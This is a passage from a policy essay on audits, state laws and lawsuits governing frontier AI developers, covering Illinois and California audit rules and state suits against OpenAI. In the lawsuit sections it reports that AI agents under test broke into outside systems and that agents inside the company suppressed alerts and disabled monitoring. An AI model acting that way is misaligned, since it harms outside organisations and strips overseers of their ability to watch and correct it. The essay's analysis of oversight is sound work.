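The company receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. It can redact on the same grounds as under SB 53. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the company show them a redacted version. If the company won't share the full text, the attorney general would probably have to use investigative powers from other laws or go to court. The drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain unredacted reports sometimes, since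 the act exempts those reports from public records requests.

A developer that fails to have an audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. An unfavorable report carries no penalty in itself, but a developer can be penalized for violating its own framework, so a report that describes a serious departure from it gives the attorney general much of the evidence for a case. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a nonprofit had to base its allegation on public documents. An Illinois auditor could have read OpenAI's internal records on whether the model needed the disputed safeguards. The penalty clause does not cover auditors, even those who sign careless reports.

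A yearly audit would come too late to stop an incident like the one in July, but it might change how staff act beforehand. They have more reason to investigate an alert properly if they know an outsider will read the alert logs.

Illinois also made it harder for a weak federal rule to replace its audits. A developer can comply with the state act by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. That standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal law based on disclosure alone would not qualify.

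### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

The two laws Newsom signed on 9 September leave audits voluntary. SB 813 lets the state recognize organizations that are good at assessing AI risk, while AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling certain audits.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for an "independent verification organisation". Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from control by the companies it assesses. A verification organisation may charge those companies market rates, provided that, as in Illinois, payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misrepresents facts, keeps poor records or has cybersecurity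 lapses. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any developer.

The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standard, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that go well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and finance. Instead of a commission, the final law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

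A company that volunteers for an assessment gains little legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can therefore cite the audit as evidence of care, and the other side can still argue that the company was careless. A safe harbour, which blocks a claim if the company meets set conditions, would have been a stronger incentive, but SB 813 does not contain one. Nor does the bill make a company liable merely for failing to meet a standard. A developer that doubts it would pass has some reason to avoid the assessment, since people suing it might obtain a critical report.

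AB 1405 takes effect more slowly. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but not a test of whether a model can hack into a server, unless the test is part of such a check. Many model evaluators may therefore not need to register.

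AB 1405 requires registered auditors to give the company a report that sets out the results, the evidence for them and any gaps in the auditors' access, and to keep the records for at least ten years. It does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. Members of the public can complain about an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

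The law's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot:

- have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, apart from reasonable pay for the audit;
- audit a system or process that it designed or ran for the company;
- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

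AB 1405 also bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have kept them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law lets an auditor join the company immediately after completing a favourable report, unless other professional rules forbid it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules on independence and reporting instead of the law's.

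### Reviews and pledges without a statute

The review of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research shows how much an outside investigator can depend on the company it investigates. OpenAI set the terms of the review. It also gave the investigators the roughly $400,000 in credits they used to run AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the California State Senate's website. The model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

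Human readers could not have worked through the records of roughly 1,200 agents in a few days, so using a model made sense. But a model might overlook what a closely related model had done in the transcripts, or describe it too favorably. A nonprofit that had to pay for the computing might have examined less. The investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that the free credits did not soften their report. It is weaker evidence of how a company would treat an investigator who had been equally harsh the year before.

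Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to a more permanent role for outside experts in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. The experts would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same month to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

The usefulness of embedded evaluators, like that of the auditors in the White House accord, depends heavily on whether they may tell anyone outside the company what they see. Anthropic had addressed this in June, when it proposed that the law require independent evaluation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the proposal would give evaluators the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would publish a review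 and, apart from protecting confidential information, would generally be free to criticize the company's conduct. If the September arrangements follow these terms, they could reveal more than an Illinois audit does. But the arrangements would still be voluntary, and evaluators who work beside the same staff every day can become reluctant to criticize them.

Eight days before Amodei's essay, state lawmakers had asked for something more ambitious. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, called on the leading companies to agree on a common pace of development. The companies would negotiate the pact, called the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), and third parties would verify it. In their letter, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) write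 that the pact would not replace government action, but that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

Verification matters more in a pact to slow down than in an ordinary audit. A developer that slows down loses ground if its rivals secretly carry on, so each has a reason to leave the pact unless it can trust the others' reports. Verifiers would probably need to see how much computing each company used and what its unreleased models could do, which companies guard closely, especially from one another. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also attract antitrust claims. In his essay, Amodei endorsed industry coordination on pace as a second step, but the step involving evaluators was the only one Anthropic committed to take alone.

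### When the company picks and pays its auditor

Both states forbid a fee that depends on the audit's outcome, so a company cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. But an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, because nothing in SB 315 or the California laws prevents a developer from replacing an auditor known for severity with a more lenient one. With perhaps five large developers in the market, a specialist auditor that loses one client could lose a fifth or more of its frontier audit work.

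The best experimental evidence on this conflict comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain plants to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the environmental regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system, run with the regulator. The trial randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

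The new system changed the auditors' incentives. Each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, whose fee was fixed in advance and came from a central pool, so the plant had no control over it. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those from the repeat checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their chimney emissions, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters,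 which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

The treated plants received all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The state AI laws adopt almost none of these changes.

| Reform in Gujarat | Illinois's SB 315 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No; the developer chooses | No; the company chooses |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No; the developer pays, but not according to the result | No; the company pays, and SB 813 bars fees tied to the result |
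| Repeat checks on a random sample | None | None; the state may investigate complaints about registered auditors |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None | None |

The laws' safeguards, such as disclosure of conflicts and limits on hiring former staff, cover relationships before or during an audit. In Gujarat, the problem was mainly the auditors' prospect of future work, and changing who chose and paid them was central to the remedy.

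The result may not apply as well to AI. Another engineer can repeat a pollution measurement, but an auditor of a safety framework often has to interpret vague promises, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's safeguards were "appropriate". A second team could still check whether the first had seen the relevant logs and reported them accurately, so repeat checks would catch at least the cruder failures. Vague standards may also worsen the conflict of interest, because a lenient auditor can defend almost any conclusion.

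Random assignment would need several qualified auditors with no ties to the developer, and there may not yet be enough. Paying auditors from a central pool looks easier to arrange. SB 315 already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act, so Illinois could collect audit fees in a similar way and pay the auditors itself. Anthropic's June proposal also suggested government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any single developer.

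### Whether enough auditors exist

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They argued that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but the Assembly committee's staff similarly concluded from the letter that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and by what standards.

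Illinois needs few audits, since only a handful of companies qualify. Finding people who can do them well is harder. An audit team has to understand how developers train and contain frontier models, know how to collect and test evidence, and have no stake in the company. Accounting firms have long experience with evidence and internal controls but may have few specialists in AI safety. SB 315 would let them contract for that expertise. Groups such as METR know the models well, but a full yearly audit of a company's controls is a different job from a short investigation of one incident.

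Developers compete for the same specialists. For example, one adviser on the Carnegie report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has gone to OpenAI, in addition to the contributor who joined Anthropic. Cooling-off rules protect independence, but they shrink the pool of people who can work on a given audit.

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for auditing company finances, but there are no comparable, generally accepted standards for frontier AI safety. The first auditors will therefore have to decide how many test records to sample or what evidence shows that a safeguard works. Their reports must describe the method they used, but the results for different developers may still be hard to compare.

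California's work on standards could help, but it may come too late for the first round of Illinois audits. The agency has until 1 January 2028, the day those audits begin, to set its criteria, and the register does not have to open until a year later. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the field had roughly a year and a half to build the expertise between the passage of SB 315 and the start of the audit duty. About a third of that time had passed by December 2026.

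Registering auditors may be expensive. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of administering it. If the estimate still held and 20 auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a nonprofit. The law doesn't require fees to cover the full cost, so the agency could charge less if the legislature made up the difference.

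## Lawsuits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue AI developers under existing laws, without waiting for the first audits. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said existing antitrust, consumer protection and criminal laws all apply to AI companies. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under consumer protection and public nuisance law. Nine other states had already sued the company, mainly over harm to users of its chatbot, ChatGPT.

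### Powers that need no AI statute

Before suing, an attorney general can usually issue an investigative subpoena, which orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions. If the company objects or sends very little, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the order. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about subjects including its advertising, its handling of health data and its models' tendency to flatter users, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to issue such subpoenas.

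Consumer protection law provides a standard for judging a company's conduct. Every state bans deceptive business practices in some form, and most also ban unfair ones. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under it, but the attorney general does not have to show that anyone did.

State attorneys general can sue over a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with public rights or safety, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. A court can order the person responsible to stop and repair the damage. Attorneys general also supervise charities, which have no shareholders to challenge managers who neglect the organisation's purpose. This power applies to OpenAI because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its for-profit business.

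None of these laws specifies how a developer must isolate a model or when it must stop a test. A court decides afterwards whether the company's conduct was deceptive, unfair or unreasonable, so a developer has less guidance in advance than a detailed safety rule would give it. But because these laws are general, a state can use them to act on an incident that legislators writing an AI statute did not foresee.

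### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants, whom the state may identify later. Much of its account of the attack matches what OpenAI has published. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act deceptively and destructively to complete a task, yet removed safeguards during testing and put the models in an environment they could exploit. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

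The state also alleges a pattern of attacks by OpenAI's agents on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* mentions access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

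The state's first of two claims is that OpenAI violated the UCL by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The evidence that OpenAI missed warnings is fairly strong, since much of it comes from the company's own technical report. Whether OpenAI deceived the public is harder to judge, because that depends on what each assurance promised, when the company made it and who was likely to see it. A general statement that the company takes security seriously would be weak evidence of deception, but a promise of constant monitoring would be much stronger evidence if nobody was monitoring the run.

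The state's second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance. California has to show harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state contends that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online outweighs its value to society. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a further allegation that OpenAI disrupted local organisations and services and so interfered with Californians' use of their property. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and the known victims include organisations in Germany and Australia, so the state may not find it easy to show how many Californians the incidents affected.

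California asks for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. It also asks for civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and a court might consider common industry practice when it decides whether OpenAI's testing was reasonable. But common practice does not excuse a company's false statement about its own safeguards.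 As of December, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

### The dispute over OpenAI's answers

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

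About seven weeks later, California accused OpenAI of obstruction. The state's attorney general says the company answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office. The public cannot easily judge who is right, because neither side has published the full exchange.

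In the inquiry, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

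The lawsuit gives California a stronger way to get the remaining information from OpenAI. During discovery, each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can settle disputes over what a company must produce and punish it for refusing. OpenAI may still persuade the judge to keep sensitive records confidential, so the state could learn a great deal that the public does not.

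### Whether the case relies on SB 53

The state appears to have built its case on laws that existed long before frontier AI, rather than on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the UCL and a section of California's Civil Code on public nuisance, and press accounts describe only those two claims. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The requested penalty of $2,500 per violation also matches the UCL, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

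California could still use SB 53 indirectly in the case, because the UCL bans "unlawful" practices and so lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles failing to follow a published safety framework, a violation of SB 53. If the state proved that OpenAI had departed from its published framework, it could argue that the practice was unlawful as well as misleading.

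California has good reasons not to make SB 53 its main claim. A state official had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for an incident report. OpenAI could also dispute which framework the law obliges it to follow. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that in May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The group considers it weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and says it mostly covers models in use outside the company, whereas the attack happened during an internal test. SB 53 requires frameworks to address internal use, so the state could challenge any gap in the new framework, but it would have to win that argument before it could prove a violation.

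In a consumer protection suit, the state can cite any public assurance the company made, whether in a framework, a blog post or an advertisement. If the company later weakens its framework, the state can still sue over its earlier statements to customers.

### How a $2,500 penalty can become a large one

If a court counted each of the 80 admitted losses of control as one violation and fined both named defendants the maximum of $2,500 per violation, the penalties would total only $400,000.

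But a court need not count incidents. In a deception case it may count the misleading communications or the people who received them, and California courts choose the unit according to the facts. *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, which an appeal court decided in 2022, shows how much this can matter. The company and its subsidiary Ethicon had played down or left out the risks of surgical mesh in their instructions and marketing. The trial court found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of California's False Advertising Law, according to the appeal court's opinion by McConnell (2022). It set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the statutory maximum, as reported by Tushnet (2022), in *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*. The sum was:

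(153,351 + 121,844) × $1,250 = $343,993,750

The appeal court removed about $42 million of the nearly $344 million verdict against Johnson & Johnson because the state had not proved what the company's representatives had told doctors in conversation, according to Mealey's *Panel Strikes $42M From Nearly $344M Verdict Against J&J* (2022). The remaining $302 million corresponds to about 241,600 violations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

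The table applies three counts of violations to OpenAI. The first is the number of incidents the company admitted, the second is the count upheld in the mesh case, and the third assumes that a court finds one violation for each of one million Californians who received a misleading assurance.

| Basis of the count | Violations | Maximum penalty for two defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Admitted losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
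| Violations upheld in the mesh case | about 241,600 | about $1.2 billion |
| One million recipients | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

These are maximum amounts, and a judge can set a much lower penalty based on how serious and deliberate the conduct was and what the company can afford. California would also have to connect the assurances to the people it wants to count toward the penalty. Patients and doctors use a medical device's instructions to make treatment decisions, but a ChatGPT subscriber may never have read a technical document about sandboxes, or may not have cared about its contents when subscribing. The state's best evidence would be safety promises OpenAI made in material for ordinary customers.

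The injunction matters more than the fine for preventing another incident. A court could require closer monitoring, stronger isolation or an independent check before risky tests resume. It would have to write those requirements precisely enough for OpenAI to follow, which is difficult when experts disagree about what makes a test safe. An order that only told OpenAI to test safely would invite another lawsuit over what "safely" means. The judge could ask outside experts for help, or the parties could agree on a monitor in a settlement.

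Disgorgement could be expensive, but the state would need to show which profits came from the alleged misconduct. An internal test produces no profit directly, so California might argue that unsafe testing let OpenAI release later models sooner or develop them for less money. Any estimate of that advantage would be contentious.

None of these final remedies is likely to come quickly. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the penalties became final in 2023. Frontier developers may replace their models several times in that time. A court can issue a temporary order much earlier if the state shows enough evidence and an urgent need.

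### The suits by eight states and Florida

On 14 October, a month before California's suit, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical. All eight allege that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy when it knew the product could cause harm, especially to children.

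The states allege that, among other harms, ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also object to its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, which they say OpenAI used to make users dependent on the product. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the chatbot, the Associated Press reported.

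Arizona's complaint gives a good picture of how far consumer protection law can stretch. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, summarizes its counts:

- false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings;
- failure to disclose design features that encourage emotional dependence;
- an unfairly dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks;
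- unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
- deception about the security of testing sandboxes and the hacking incidents that followed.

The last count overlaps with California's case, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. California's suit was the first by a state to focus mainly on the cyberattacks. Reuters called it the first by a state over the attacks, but the October complaints had already used the Hugging Face incident as evidence.

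The other differences reflect each state's laws. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, defective design, public nuisance and violations of its children's online privacy law. Montana relies on its own privacy statute. Iowa cites harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties there. The eight states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets certain conditions.

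Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The eighth, Kris Mayes of Arizona, is a Democrat, as is Bonta. Support for these cases therefore comes from both parties, even though President Trump has opposed state AI safety laws. Iowa and 14 other states, all with Republican attorneys general, had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident in August. Republican attorneys general had already sued other technology companies over harm to children, and the OpenAI cases extend that work to AI.

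Filing separately lets the states put their cases before local juries and use the penalties in their own statutes. They can still share the cost of preparing evidence. But courts may define deception differently or issue conflicting orders, and OpenAI cannot easily run one national training programme under incompatible rules. This could make a common settlement attractive to both sides.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June and is seeking an unusually strong order. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint contains ten counts, including deception, negligence and public nuisance, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. After the Hugging Face incident, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from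 working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a state court granted the injunction, it would impose an independent check that neither Florida nor federal law now requires.

### What earlier nuisance cases suggest

States have won very large settlements in cases that included nuisance claims, but courts have often rejected those claims. In the best-known example, the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, states sued cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating smokers, relying on several legal theories, including nuisance. In 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept restrictions on advertising. Because the companies settled, courts decided little about whether selling cigarettes was a nuisance, though a federal judge in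 Texas had dismissed that state's nuisance claim in 1997.

The opioid cases tested the theory more thoroughly. In 2019, Oklahoma won a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of the painkillers. The state's supreme court reversed it in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and sale of a lawful product. The court based this partly on the company's lack of control over the drugs after selling them. The same year, a judge in Orange County, California, ruled against local governments with similar claims because they had not proved that false marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. Ohio's supreme court held in 2024 that the state's product liability law barred such claims. Even so, Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle opioid cases across the country.

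California's courts have been more receptive in at least one case. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. The case supports Bonta's emphasis on what OpenAI knew, though it concerned a poison present in many Californian homes.

California's claim against OpenAI avoids some of the weaknesses of the opioid cases. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in its own tests, much as a factory runs the equipment that pollutes its neighbours' land. It had not sold them, and no customer or doctor stood between the company and the harm, so the objection about control has less force. California has a harder time showing that intrusions into particular computer systems, plus the risk of worse ones, interfere with a right shared by the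 public. OpenAI could argue that the victims have ordinary legal claims of their own and that a threat to power grids or hospitals remains speculative. California can answer that agents have repeatedly entered outside systems, and that courts do not have to wait for a disaster before stopping a dangerous activity.

Arkansas and Florida are bringing nuisance claims over a product that people chose to use, so those claims look more like the opioid cases. Their consumer protection claims probably have a better chance, as the social media cases suggest. A group of 33 states sued Meta in 2023, mainly under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, alleging that it had misled the public about its platforms' effects on young people. Zweifel-Keegan writes that such consumer protection theories succeeded in the multistate settlement with Meta of August 2026.

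The Meta settlement is good evidence that coordinated states can get a large technology company to settle, and Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the suits against OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about how a court would rule, because a settlement does not establish that the states' legal theory was correct. It is also of little help in assessing the claims over agent testing, since the Meta dispute concerned a product that children were already using.

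### The conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

A year before these suits, California and Delaware used charity law to impose safety conditions on OpenAI without going to trial. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its commercial activities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also had authority because OpenAI holds charitable assets and does business there.

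The two attorneys general could have delayed or blocked the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Neither state objected to the revised plan in October 2025. The plan gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% in the business, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

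California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms, many of which match Delaware's:

- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
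- Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, including a change of control or moving the headquarters out of the state.

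These terms give California some powers that it lacks over other developers. Bonta's office can ask about incidents at the quarterly meetings and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the major changes. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, so the state could ask a judge to enforce a condition that OpenAI broke. The agreement also preserves each side's rights in other litigation, so California did not give up its ability to sue over unsafe testing. Bonta named the nonprofit as a defendant in November but based the case on consumer protection and nuisance, not on these conditions.

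The agreement contains no schedule of fines, and it leaves the power to halt a release with OpenAI's committee, not the state. Critics at the time doubted that the nonprofit would be independent enough to use its powers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every nonprofit director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, who was due by late October. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, or that the committee had known about the earlier sandbox failures.

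Some evidence suggests that the committee does more than approve the company's decisions. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. But the committee had held its main powers since September 2024, before the agreement, so the states did more to protect those powers than to create them. Power over releases alone would also have done little to stop the July attack, which came from models being tested. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to use its wider authority over how OpenAI develops its models.

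Charity law gave the two states leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. They have no such leverage over Google, Meta or xAI, which no charity controls, and they may not soon regain it over OpenAI. According to Lyn, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but a listing that left the nonprofit in control would not necessarily require the 21-day notice.

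## Private lawsuits, liability and insurance

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer without waiting for an attorney general to act. They usually sue for a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. The prospect of paying compensation can also make a company more careful. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech organisation FIRE, cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The best-known cases involve chatbots that allegedly led users to hurt themselves or others. Tort law has dealt far less with the cyberattacks and weapons that SB 53 addresses.

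### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff who claims it must prove four things:

- **Duty:** the developer owed the plaintiff a legal duty to take care.
- **Breach:** the developer was less careful than a reasonable company would have been.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
- **Injury:** the plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

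Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective but need not prove that the company was careless. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. A careful company can therefore be liable, though the plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused an injury. FIRE writes that plaintiffs in AI cases often rely most heavily on this theory because they would have to prove more in a negligence claim.

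Causation is hard to prove when a chatbot's words are the alleged cause, because a person decided to act on them. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone who could have prevented the attack, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked the court on 25 November to dismiss amended versions of several suits.

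The injury requirement can also defeat a claim. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed an addictive product, because the state's product liability law required a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites that decision as a sign of the defences AI companies can raise even if they have no immunity from suit.

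A lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident would raise different problems. As with California's nuisance claim, no user's decision came between OpenAI and the break-in. A California law also bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI breached its duty by letting the test continue after the alert of 27 June. But courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and the known losses were limited. A successful suit might therefore cost OpenAI little, even though the attack revealed a serious danger.

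### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-play chatbot service Character.AI, after her teenage son's suicide. She alleged that the design of the company's chatbots led users like him to confuse fiction with reality. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The case settled before the court decided whether those claims were true, according to Mondaq. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings such cases, still listed it as active on 18 February 2026, perhaps because the settlement was not yet complete.

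The settlement makes *Garcia* less useful to other plaintiffs, because no jury weighed the evidence on causation and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts can follow her ruling but do not have to.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending, and no verdict had become public by December 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege among other things that ChatGPT failed to disengage from conversations when it should have. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered *Raine* coordinated with other suits against OpenAI (Murphy, 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions but does not decide liability.

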